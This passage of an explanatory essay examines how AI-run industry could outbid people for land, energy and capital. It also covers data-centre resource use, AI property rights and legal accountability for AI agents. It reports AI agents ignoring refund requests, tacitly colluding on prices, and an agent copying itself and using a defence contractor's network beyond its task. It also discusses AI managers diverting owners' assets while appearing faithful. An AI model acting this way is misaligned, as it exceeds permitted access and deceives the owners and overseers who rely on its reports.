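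Illinois still grows corn because developers want only certain fields. Mauro found that sites within half a mile of a substation sell for about twice as much as similar sites two to five miles away. A field far from the grid is worth little more than its value for growing crops. In the Illinois survey, 80% of respondents said that an energy lease raises the price of farmland, which helps owners but hurts tenants who hope to buy.

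### What a higher corn price would do

If machine industry wanted nearly all the land, food prices would rise and draw some of it back into farming. Solar leases give a rough idea of how far prices would have to rise. A typical lease of $1,500 an acre, or $3,700 a hectare, pays about $2,760 a hectare more than crops on the best soil. Purdue University (2026) puts the yield of top land in neighbouring Indiana at 237 bushels of corn an acre, or 586 a hectare, and farm managers in Illinois expect a price of $4.54 a bushel. If farming costs stayed the same and landlords received the whole increase, corn would have to rise by $4.71 a bushel, to about $9.25, before a landlord preferred a corn farmer to a solar company.

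Solar companies could then raise their offers. By a cautious estimate, a hectare of panels in the Midwest yields 740 megawatt-hours a year, so each extra cent that buyers pay per kilowatt-hour adds $7,400 a year to what the hectare can earn. The last column below is based on about nine bushels of corn containing a year's calories for one person.

| Extra price machine industry pays for power | Rent that panels could offer per hectare | Corn price needed to match it, per bushel | Cost of a year's calories |
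|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,700 | $9 | $84 |
| 1 cent per kWh | $11,100 | $22 | $198 |
| 5 cents per kWh | $40,700 | $72 | $656 |

Even in the last row, someone with $20,000 a year could keep a share of a cornfield in production. Higher prices would also divert corn from uses that feed few people, such as motor fuel. People with modest incomes would therefore not starve from being outbid alone, unless AI-run firms were willing to pay far more for electricity than any buyer does now.

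People with no income cannot pay $84. Markets respond to what people can spend, so the price of corn could stay low while these people starved. Ireland exported food during the famine of the 1840s because buyers abroad had money and many of the hungry did not. People living on $3 a day would be in danger well before the average person, since in the last row plain corn would take 60% of their income. This check on machine industry therefore depends on how income is distributed, and it would weaken as automation removed wages, unless dividends or benefits replaced them.

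### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's total. That total was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In November 2026, the agency projected that data centres would double their use to 1,000 TWh by 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

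That is very small compared with the scenarios. Solar panels could generate all 1,000 TWh on about 1.35 million hectares, less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. The data centres themselves need far less land. Jacobs cites a projection of about 16,000 hectares (40,000 acres) worldwide over five years.

The growth rate of data centres' electricity use matters more than its present level. Solar panels on half the world's cropland would generate about 580,000 TWh a year, 580 times what data centres are expected to use in 2030. If their use then doubled every five years, it would reach that level around 2076. If it instead grew by 50% a year, as the use of AI-focused data centres did in 2025, it would get there around 2046. Neither date is a forecast, since no industry has grown so fast for so long, but the gap between them shows that today's small share is a poor guide to what a much faster-growing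 economy would use.

Households are most likely to notice outbidding first in their electricity bills. The IEA says data centres can push prices up or down. In an invented example, a region spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 TWh, so these costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 5 TWh. If the region had capacity to spare, the same costs are spread over 15 TWh and fall to 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it has to spend another $800 million a year on plants and lines, they rise to 12 cents, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $200 more. Regulators could prevent the increase by charging the data centre for the expansion. They also have to guard against overbuilding, because data centres fill up gradually and their operators often request larger connections than they first need.

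Data centres would use little water by global standards, but they can use a lot locally. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. If all data centres in 2030 got rid of all their heat this way, they would evaporate about 1.5 cubic kilometres of water a year, compared with the roughly 2,800 cubic kilometres that farming withdraws. The power stations that supply them would use additional water. A one-gigawatt site cooled this way would evaporate about 36 million litres a day, enough for a town of 120,000 people using 300 litres each. Closed cooling systems use much less water but usually need more electricity.

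### Gas turbines and the climate

Pollution may be the more immediate problem, because American developers who face long waits for grid connections are turning to gas. In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because these sites have no grid to fall back on, they need generating capacity 30% to 70% above their demand. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* reports much larger plans, with about 180 gigawatts of gas plants planned for American data centres, but the IEA found in April that only around a fifth of on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building.

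Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles. Catalytic equipment removes most of the oxides, but like the filter on the tile factory's kilns, it costs money and mainly protects the neighbours. The damage depends heavily on where a turbine is, so national totals are a poor measure of it. Backup generators add to the pollution. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* mentions thousands of them at one site in Northern Virginia, some as big as a rail car.

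In November the IEA projected that data centres' carbon emissions would rise by 70% by 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. In April the agency projected that they would be about 350 million tonnes in 2035, only 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. The larger problem comes from economies that people run. The world is on course for about 2.5°C of warming by 2100 under stated policies and 2.9°C under those already in force, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). AI-run firms would operate in economies where people have known about this harm for decades but have neither priced it nor stopped it.

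### Who still decides

People still decide how land, energy and clean air are used, and some landowners turn down large sums. Mervin Raudabaugh, a Pennsylvania farmer, refused about $15.7 million for his 261 acres. That is $60,000 an acre, about ten times the American cropland average of $6,020 in USDA NASS's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026). He instead accepted $1.9 million from a preservation programme. He keeps the land and can sell it, but future owners may only farm it. A Kentucky family turned down $26 million for half of their 1,200 acres because they did not want to be the reason their farm became a data centre.

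An AI system told to maximise the value of either farm would almost certainly have sold. These owners cared about something a profit target would leave out, and they could act on it because the decision was theirs. Refusals do not stop the industry, though, because a developer needs only enough willing sellers in one suitable place, and some of the Kentucky family's neighbours sold.

Governments have more power than individual owners, and they use it both to hold back data centres and to speed them up. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection and halted new connections until the audit is complete. Mauro reports that this affected about 1,800 projects, which had asked for 474 gigawatts. In Congress, members of both parties advanced a bill that would speed up data centres and fossil fuel projects by limiting environmental reviews.

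### AI agents that share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tests whether AI agents can keep a shared resource from running out, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same time and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, so the agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the stock falls from 100 to 80, then to 40, and the third month's fishing empties the lake. A run lasts up to 12 months, and the group survives if the fish last the full 12. Two other versions involve a shared pasture and pollution.

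Most of the models failed to keep the resource going. Small ones such as Llama-3-8B never got past the first month, and the best model succeeded in just under 54% of its runs. The larger models did better with the lake than with the pasture or pollution, although the three tasks have much the same structure. Letting the agents talk to each other helped, and so did prompting them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The researchers concluded that most failures came from the agents' poor foresight about the effects of the group's choices.

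*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the experiment with other models. DeepSeek-V3 managed the resource well, performing about the same as GPT-4-turbo. In a reversed version, where agents had to clear away harmful rubbish, even the small GPT-4o-mini passed. The description of the resource affected agents' behaviour in ways that were hard to predict, so success at managing fish may not carry over to limiting smog.

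These survival rates are weak evidence about the best current models. Even *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) ran the fishing task with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3, which are well behind the models companies now use. Better models will probably stop emptying the lake by mistake. The paper's teams also consisted of copies of a single model, unlike an industry of rivals.

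The extinction scenarios are dangerous because an AI-run firm could pollute the air, foresee the result perfectly and lose nothing. GovSim also leaves this out. Its agents lose their own income when the fish die, so foresight is enough to make them careful. A fairer test would pay the agents to use up a resource that only other people need. In Vending-Bench, some agents ignored refund requests once nothing forced them to pay, which suggests that models would differ a good deal on such a test.

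### Efficiency, clean power and empty land

There are good reasons to expect machine industry to leave people more resources than the scenarios allow. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But companies have used these savings to do harder work, and total energy use has kept rising. Agents and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text, so it would take roughly two to four years of efficiency gains at the recent rate to offset the switch to these uses. AI could also save energy elsewhere, up to 3% of the world's final consumption by 2035 if companies adopt it widely. The economic growth it brings could add 1% to 4% to demand, so the two effects may roughly cancel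 out.

Clean power output is growing much faster than data centres' electricity use. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA forecasts that output from renewables will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, including more than 600 TWh from solar. One year's growth in solar would exceed the five-year increase in data-centre use. Renewables should supply half the world's electricity by 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Comparing growth in this way makes data centres look slightly less harmful than they are, because the clean power they use does not replace coal elsewhere.

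The pollution seems to depend more on policy than on the machines. In 2030, the same kinds of servers will get about 70% of their electricity from renewables in the European Union, about 60% from gas in the United States and about half from coal in China. Laws explain part of the difference, as do cheap American gas and Chinese coal. The IEA likewise expects energy demand to depend much more on energy policy and technology than on any growth that AI brings.

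Machines don't need fertile soil, so AI-run firms could use land that people can't farm. The Sahara covers more than 900 million hectares, over half the area of the world's cropland, and a solar panel there produces considerably more electricity than one in Illinois. A nuclear plant produces roughly forty times as much electricity per hectare as Midwestern solar panels. Companies now prefer farmland largely because it is flat, cheap and close to power lines. An industry large enough to threaten the food supply could afford to build its own lines, so it would have good reason to use deserts first. It might still take the farmland afterwards if it kept growing.

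### How fast could machine industry grow?

Equipment shortages currently slow the industry more than physical limits do. In its November outlook, the IEA lists bottlenecks in grid connections, memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment, and expects the supply problems to last for years. AI-run factories might clear such bottlenecks faster than people do, but physical limits would still constrain them.

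The energy needed to build new energy sources limits how fast they can expand. A solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, so an industry that put all its power into making more panels could roughly double its output each year. Starting from the 1,000 TWh expected in 2030, it would need a little over nine years to match the output of panels covering half the world's cropland. That is a minimum, because mining, manufacturing and installation would slow the expansion considerably. But governments could not count on the energy limit alone to give them many decades to respond.

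Waste heat is a more distant limit. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre. If the world used a hundred times as much energy as today, all of it from nuclear fission or fusion, the heat alone would warm the planet by something like 3°C, about as much as that doubling would. Energy use would grow a hundredfold in around 156 years at 3% a year, but in less than 18 years at 30%.

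Growth in solar power would be limited by land long before it was limited by heat, since panels on half the world's cropland would supply only about three times the energy humanity uses now. Fusion wouldn't take up that farmland, so energy use could grow enough for heat to become the problem. Chips can run at 80°C, so machine industry could keep operating on a hotter planet with higher cooling costs, while outdoor work and farming became impossible in some places.

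## Would wealth protect its owners?

A rich person could stay cool and well fed even if the planet were hotter and land more expensive, at least for a while. In the corn examples, someone with $20,000 a year could still afford food, but most people get their income from work, which automation threatens. People who own the machines seem much safer. Economists broadly agree that full automation would shift income towards owners, but not on how much. It is less clear whether owners could keep this income, or whether it would buy them everything they need.

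### Why income would shift to owners

Capital's share is the part of a country's income that goes to owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets rather than to workers. In rich countries it has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich would own more and more because they save more and earn higher returns. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. A second kiln is of little use to a tile factory with staff for only one. As owners added equipment, each new piece earned less and workers became more valuable.

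The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In the standard formula, when capital per worker grows by a factor of *g*, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

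*g*^((σ − 1)/σ).

As owners accumulate capital, their share of income falls if σ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The examples below start with a capital share of 40% and multiply capital per worker by 100, with no other change in technology.

| σ | Capital's share of income | Wages, as a multiple of the start | Output, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
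| 1 | 40% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 87% | 4.6 | 21 |
| Infinite (machines can fully replace workers) | 98.5% | 1 | 41 |

Most past estimates put σ below 1. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to raise it, because machines would no longer need people to run them. Workers still gain when σ is 2, though much less than owners. When machines can fully replace workers, adding more machines has no effect on wages, and if machines became cheaper, wages would fall with their cost. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to the essay, Trammell points out that every standard model of automation leads to a labour share near zero if automation goes far enough. If machines could do everything people do and greatly outnumbered them, most income would go to the machines' owners.

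Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share can rise without approaching 100%. People add capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and give them the return they want for waiting. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, new equipment has to earn 33% a year, however much already exists. Once a shortage of land or energy pushes returns below that, people stop accumulating capital, perhaps when its share is 70% or 80%.

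His argument about shortages is stronger than his argument about lost value. Computers lose value quickly because better ones keep getting cheaper, but falling prices also let investors buy more computing for each dollar. The amount of computing can therefore keep growing even when its total market value does not.

Human work could also remain a bottleneck. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), workers keep a fixed share of income if machines cannot do one essential physical task. If physical work accounts for a fifth of the value of output, workers keep 20% of income, however much computing power firms add. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. Wages could rise forever if there were always enough tasks too complex for machines. Past data show little sign of income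 shifting towards the owners of machines. Rognlie (2016) found that the long-term rise in capital's share of income in large rich countries, after subtracting depreciation, came entirely from housing.

Owners as a group can also gain while some of them lose. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by 0.35%. Each unit of AI capital earns 4.7% less because it is less scarce. Owners of AI together receive about 5% more, but an owner who adds nothing to her holdings receives 4.7% less. Owners therefore need capital that stays scarce. In a thought experiment in *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones considers the extreme case, where capital is so abundant that, like air, it has no price and earns nothing.

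### What money could buy

The blogger L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, expects money to become more powerful once artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all human work. Today, even rich people struggle to hire top talent, because the best people are rare and hard to identify, and many care more about a mission than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began and funded it better for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it by a wide margin. With AGI, developers could copy the best artificial researcher for anyone who can afford the computing. A rich person could then buy medical research, legal advice and protection without persuading anyone to work for them.

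Everyone else would lose influence. Modern states educate their citizens and allow them a good deal of freedom partly because they need skilled workers. L Rudolf L expects this to end, along with social mobility, since nobody could build a fortune from talent alone. In his best case, the world resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. In his worst case, humanity dies out because states and companies gain more by spending resources on AI than on people. So even in the best-known argument that capital will matter more, the owners of capital might not survive.

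### How owners could lose out

European aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and most of the political power. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence. The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses this history in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* to argue that people could lose control of the economy in the same way, even if they owned all of it at the start.

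The aristocrats' problem was partly that they owned the wrong kind of capital. In an invented example, a field earns its owner £100 a year from wheat but would earn £1,000 as the site of a mill. The landowner doesn't understand mills, and a neighbour has a similar field to let, so the mill owner can rent the land for £110 and keep the rest. To capture the whole gain, landowners would have had to act as a monopoly and know what every tenant could earn. Millidge expects capital owners to face the same difficulty with AI agents that understand new industries better than the owners do.

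Index funds are only a partial defence, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private. According to Trammell and Patel, privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If these firms now grew by 20% a year and listed ones by 8%, listed companies' share would fall from 81% to 34% in 20 years. A fund that held all the listed companies would be worth 4.7 times as much, but its owners would have a much smaller share of corporate capital. The real gap may be narrower, because listed companies own stakes in private ones and successful private firms often list later.

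Even small losses would compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, that share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents keep less than half of the value in each round, which would reduce their share to about 3% within five rounds. He accepts that they might still live far better than they do today, much as a modestly rich person now lives more comfortably than a medieval lord did.

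Owners could lose control well before they lose their shares, as in Critch's production web, where directors no longer understand their own companies. Someone with tiny stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* imagines some French nobles making law and finance so complex that the others lost their property by due process instead of violence. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that capital keeps its value only while investors can get reliable information.

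One reader of Millidge's essay disputed its history, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average leaves out the families that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and nobody in the discussion knew how many had kept their fortunes.

The parallel is also weaker than it looks, because industrialists' skills were scarce, while many landowners had land to rent out. Developers can copy a skilled AI system, so the scarce input would be the computers it runs on. Owners of suitable computers could charge for their use, so they would benefit more than owners of farmland or houses. Another reader noted that faithful AI systems would remove wealth owners' disadvantage in knowledge. It would be as if the aristocracy had employed industrialists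 who worked only to enrich it.

The dilution argument also requires a non-human recipient for the wealth that owners lose. Industrialists were people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing when they overtook the landowners. Humanity's share falls only if AI systems can own property themselves, or can keep control of companies' money regardless of who legally owns the shares.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

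In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why strong groups so seldom rob weak ones. A majority could seize the savings of retired people and stop supporting them, but this would take a lot of organising, and retired people have friends and business partners who would resist. Success would also make the next robbery easier, so every other small group would fear for its property. Hanson thinks powerful robots would reason the same way if they used the same law as humans to keep the peace among themselves.

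*Prefer law to values* (2009) compares people in this future to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree needs neighbours who respect property more than she needs neighbours who share her values. Even a tiny share of a vast machine economy could pay for a comfortable life.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* updates the argument. The other 49 American states could take about $1 trillion of property in Alaska by amending the constitution or by force. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned food between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says his argument holds even if people live entirely on their investments, because robbing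 them could still disrupt the capital markets that AI systems use.

Hanson's conditions are demanding, because they require AI systems to gain power gradually and peacefully and to remain closely integrated with human society. Assadi adds that the argument fails if one system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property law. It would also fail if they could agree to protect only one another's property.

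That last possibility is the most troubling, because societies have often combined secure property for insiders with theft from outsiders. In the 1830s the United States expelled the Cherokees from land that treaties had promised them. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, since other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars that followed were worse. But white Americans kept trusting their own deeds and bank accounts, because they could see the policy was not aimed at them. AI systems could draw an equally clear line between themselves and people, though companies owned jointly by both would blur it.

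Joint ownership would require AI systems to have property rights, which they lack today. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law people and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though conflict harms both. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Unlike Assadi, they expect AI systems to want to buy human labour. But AI systems with property rights could also save and invest, which would again cause the dilution Millidge describes. Owners might therefore have to accept a shrinking share of the economy in exchange for a more secure claim to it.

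### How far money helps against each harm

Wealth protects its owners best against the loss of wages. At a 4% return, $1 million earns $40,000 a year, as much as a job at the tile factory paid. That income can continue indefinitely if the investment keeps its value and the owner spends only the return. An owner who spends the capital might never rebuild it, because they would have no wages to save.

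Wealth also protects its owners well against rising land and food prices. On the figures used for Illinois, a year's supply of plain corn would not cost $20,000 until machine industry was paying about $1.75 more per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Shareholders have some further protection because they own the profits that let companies outbid people for land. They lose this further protection if the companies never pay out their profits, or if the highest bidders are private firms whose shares ordinary investors cannot buy.

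Owners can pay for checks against diversion by their own AI systems, and a large fortune could easily absorb a loss of 6.6%, the highest of Pinter's rough estimates. But once nobody can tell a faithful system from one that only looks faithful, spending more on AI auditors may just add auditors with the same flaw.

Holding assets in several countries protects against expropriation by any one government. It gives little protection if property law fails everywhere, because shares and bank deposits are claims that courts have to enforce. Owners could also lose their capital lawfully, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, where some countries ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots as a form of slavery. By Hanson's reasoning, a robbery has to be worth the trouble of organising, so people who owned nearly everything would be a more tempting target than people who owned 1%.

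Guards and remote houses can protect a family during a riot or a short war, but they help much less in a long political upheaval. L Rudolf L cites the history book *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Robot armies could make revolutions easier to suppress, but the rich would then depend on whoever controlled the robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. Such viruses would threaten rich people too, but a reader replied that they threaten people much more than they threaten states run by machines.

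Damage to the air and climate is the hardest to escape. The tile factory's owners could move away from its smoke, and people in a polluted region can filter the air in their homes. If outdoor farming failed as well, the rich could grow food under lamps. If 1.5% of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take roughly 70,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or $7,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A millionaire could afford that for decades, provided that the power supply and the AI systems maintaining it kept working, but would be confined to a sealed building.

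### Four people compared

Few people have enough capital for any of this. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of Americans held 54% of the listed shares that households owned, and the next 9% held 39%, according to figures that Trammell and Patel compiled. The poorest half held 1%. The average person in the top 1% therefore owned about 2,700 times as much in shares as the average person in the bottom half.

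The table compares four invented people, none of whom has a job after full automation. It assumes a 4% return and leaves out government payments.

| Person | Investments | Yearly income | Income after losing 95% of investments | Nearest danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shareholder | $100 million | $4 million | $200,000 | Losing control of AI managers |
| Pensioner with an index fund | $500,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | A fall in the fund's value or payouts |
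| Worker without assets | None | None | None | Lost wages |
| Citizen of a country with little AI capital | None | None | None | Lost wages, with little local profit to tax |

The large shareholder can survive almost any purely financial loss. She can also buy into private companies and hire people to watch their managers. Her remaining dangers are ones everyone faces, such as war, the collapse of property law and a ruined climate. She has more reason than most to want strong courts and clean air, but if she holds her shares through funds told only to maximise returns, those funds may use her capital in ways that harm both.

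The pensioner has much less room to absorb losses. Her fund protects her from lost wages and probably grows with the listed part of the economy, but she has to spend most of what it pays, and she relies on fund managers to notice diversion. A state pension could help. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that nearly every rich country already makes large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little, so such support can last even when its recipients lack economic bargaining power. But these payments have always depended on taxes from an economy that still needed most adults to work.

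The worker is vulnerable as soon as wages stop. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many poorer families hold most of their wealth in a house. This saves them rent, but an ordinary house is not used to make chips or robots, so its value will not necessarily rise as the machine economy grows. The median American house costs about as much as 450 acres of pasture in Montana, and that pasture could become much more valuable if solar panels and factories spread that far. For income, the worker would have to rely on relatives, charity or the state.

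A citizen of a country with little AI capital may not be able to rely on the state either. Poor countries have grown by combining imported machines with cheap local labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this source of growth to disappear once machines no longer need workers. Minerals and farmland would not replace it for long. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, so if the poorer half of humanity owned all of them and had no other income, each person would receive a tenth of the world average. Foreigners already own much of what poor countries have, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

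Emigration would also become harder, because rich countries would no longer need foreign workers. People in poor countries would then have to rely on generosity from abroad. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double about 16 times before they could give everyone on Earth $500,000. That would take 42 years if the fortunes grew by 30% a year, and more than 160 years at 7%. Much smaller gifts could prevent starvation far sooner, but people in poor countries would have no vote on whether to make them.

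## Could laws and public institutions protect everyone else?

People with neither wages nor shares would depend on what governments could make AI-run firms do. Existing laws require companies to pay for damage, compete and pay tax. But legislators wrote those laws for companies run and staffed by people, and many of the laws rely on something automation could remove, such as a manager a court can punish or a payroll officials can tax.

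### Who answers for a company without managers

No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI system cannot own shares, sign a contract in its own name or face a lawsuit. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. A company, however, is a legal person no matter who or what makes its decisions. If an AI system ran the tile factory, the factory's supply contracts would still bind the company.

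Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires every company director to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. Neither requires human managers or employees. The tile factory could therefore dismiss its managing director as long as the three owners sat on the board.

Other kinds of business have looser rules. In an American limited liability company, the founding agreement largely decides who manages. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up such a company, give software control of it and then leave the company. Davis cites another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, who thinks this could let software exercise a company's rights, including the right to spend money on political campaigns. The idea is legally doubtful, because many states dissolve a company that has no members.

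A human board protects people only if it supervises. Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks and to act on warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. A board that left legal compliance to an AI system and never looked at the results would risk a similar lawsuit.

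The standard is low, though. Directors generally lose such cases only if they made no real effort or knowingly ignored a problem. A board that read a monthly report from its AI system would probably meet the standard even if the report was wrong. And because directors owe this duty to the company, the tile factory's neighbours could not use it to sue over smoke that the law permits.

Outsiders can see little of what company boards know about AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Almost none mentioned the concentration of power or the pressure to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which experts had ranked among the most severe risks. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a company may manage a risk without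 publishing anything about it. But requiring companies to disclose information can change how they behave. After Britain made listed companies report their carbon emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors.

### Tracing an AI agent to an owner

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new connection runs partly through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can determine which one decided to use that network.

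Their remedy is the "A-corp", a new kind of company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would name its human owners. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its AI manager could use to give other agents limited permissions. At the tile factory, one agent might be allowed to buy up to $100 of glaze, and another only to read suppliers' prices. A supplier's computer would check the permission against the register before accepting an order, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permissions back to the factory and its owners.

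Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AI agents directly, because owners cannot watch everything the agents do. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty that takes these away gives it a reason to obey the law, even if obeying the law is not one of its goals. They expect that A-corps would go bankrupt if they let unreliable agents waste their assets, and that the survivors would be those whose AI managers pursue one consistent goal.

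However, as Arbel and colleagues accept, an AI manager may pursue a consistent goal that differs from the owners' goal. They suggest that the owners of a profitable A-corp might let the AI manager spend part of the assets on its own aims, as a kind of salary. This would turn some diversion into an agreed cost, but the owners would still need another way to find out how much the system was taking without permission.

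Another weakness is limited liability, since Arbel and colleagues would normally let owners lose no more than they had invested. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million, and a precaution costing $200,000 would remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage. The precaution is worth $500,000 to society. But the A-corp cannot pay more than it has, so the precaution saves it only $50,000 on average, and a profit-seeking manager skips it. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily. Compulsory insurance would address the problem before an accident, if insurers could judge the risk.

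People who want to avoid the law would not register voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose eventually making registration compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public, and penalising businesses that trade with unregistered ones. They point out that banks already have to check who their customers are. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone part of the way by recognising organisations that people govern through software, but no government has yet created an A-corp.

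Some AI agents might have no known owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes an automated newsletter that collects articles, charges subscribers and pays for its own computing. If the record of its owner disappeared, it could keep operating, but nobody would pay tax on its profits. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people might deliberately give up ownership of their AI and keep using its services tax-free.

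The size of that advantage depends on how profitable the business is. Suppose a tax-filing service has costs of $9 per customer and needs $1 of profit after tax. At the American corporate rate of 21%, it has to charge $10.27. An untaxed competitor could charge $10, which is less than 3% cheaper. If costs were $5 and the required profit $5, the taxed service would have to charge $11.33, and the untaxed one would be about 12% cheaper.

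Fagan would use old property rules to assign AI agents owners. If investigators can trace an agent to its creator, the creator would own it and whatever it produces, just as a farmer owns his cow's calves. This would preserve the incentive to build useful agents and give victims someone to sue. If nobody can trace an agent running on a cloud provider's servers, the first person to gain control of it would own it and become responsible for its taxes. Governments could pay a bounty when capturing an agent costs more than the agent is worth.

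He rejects the simpler idea of taxing the agent itself, because the agent could create other untraceable agents and hide its income with them. His own rule has the side effect of rewarding people for breaking into software that appears to have no owner, some of which will belong to people who merely value privacy. A compulsory register would make it easier to tell their software from software that has no owner.

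### Cheap goods and competition law

Critch's production web avoids trouble with the courts because its goods are cheap. Under the consumer welfare standard, American judges look for higher prices, lower output, poorer quality or less innovation, and they would usually find none of these.

Environmental law would have to deal with the loss of farmland, water and oxygen, because this is an externality that a hundred small companies can cause as easily as one large one. Stricter competition law would not help much with that, but it could still keep companies small enough for others to refuse to trade with them, as Chassang's scheme for AI agents that police one another requires.

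Price-fixing is a more ordinary problem. American law bans competitors from agreeing on prices, but without an agreement, a seller may charge a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same. The pricing programs that learned to avoid undercutting each other never communicated, so companies using them might not be breaking the law. It would be much easier to prosecute a case like that of the Arena agents, which emailed each other about the price of water.

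Recent rules and cases mostly concern competitors that share software:

- In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Using the same supplier was not enough without an agreement among the hotels or a pooling of their confidential data.
- In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage could no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to set current rents, and could train its models only on such data that was at least a year old.
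- New York has banned software that coordinates rents among landlords since December 2025.
- Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has made such agreements easier to allege in court.

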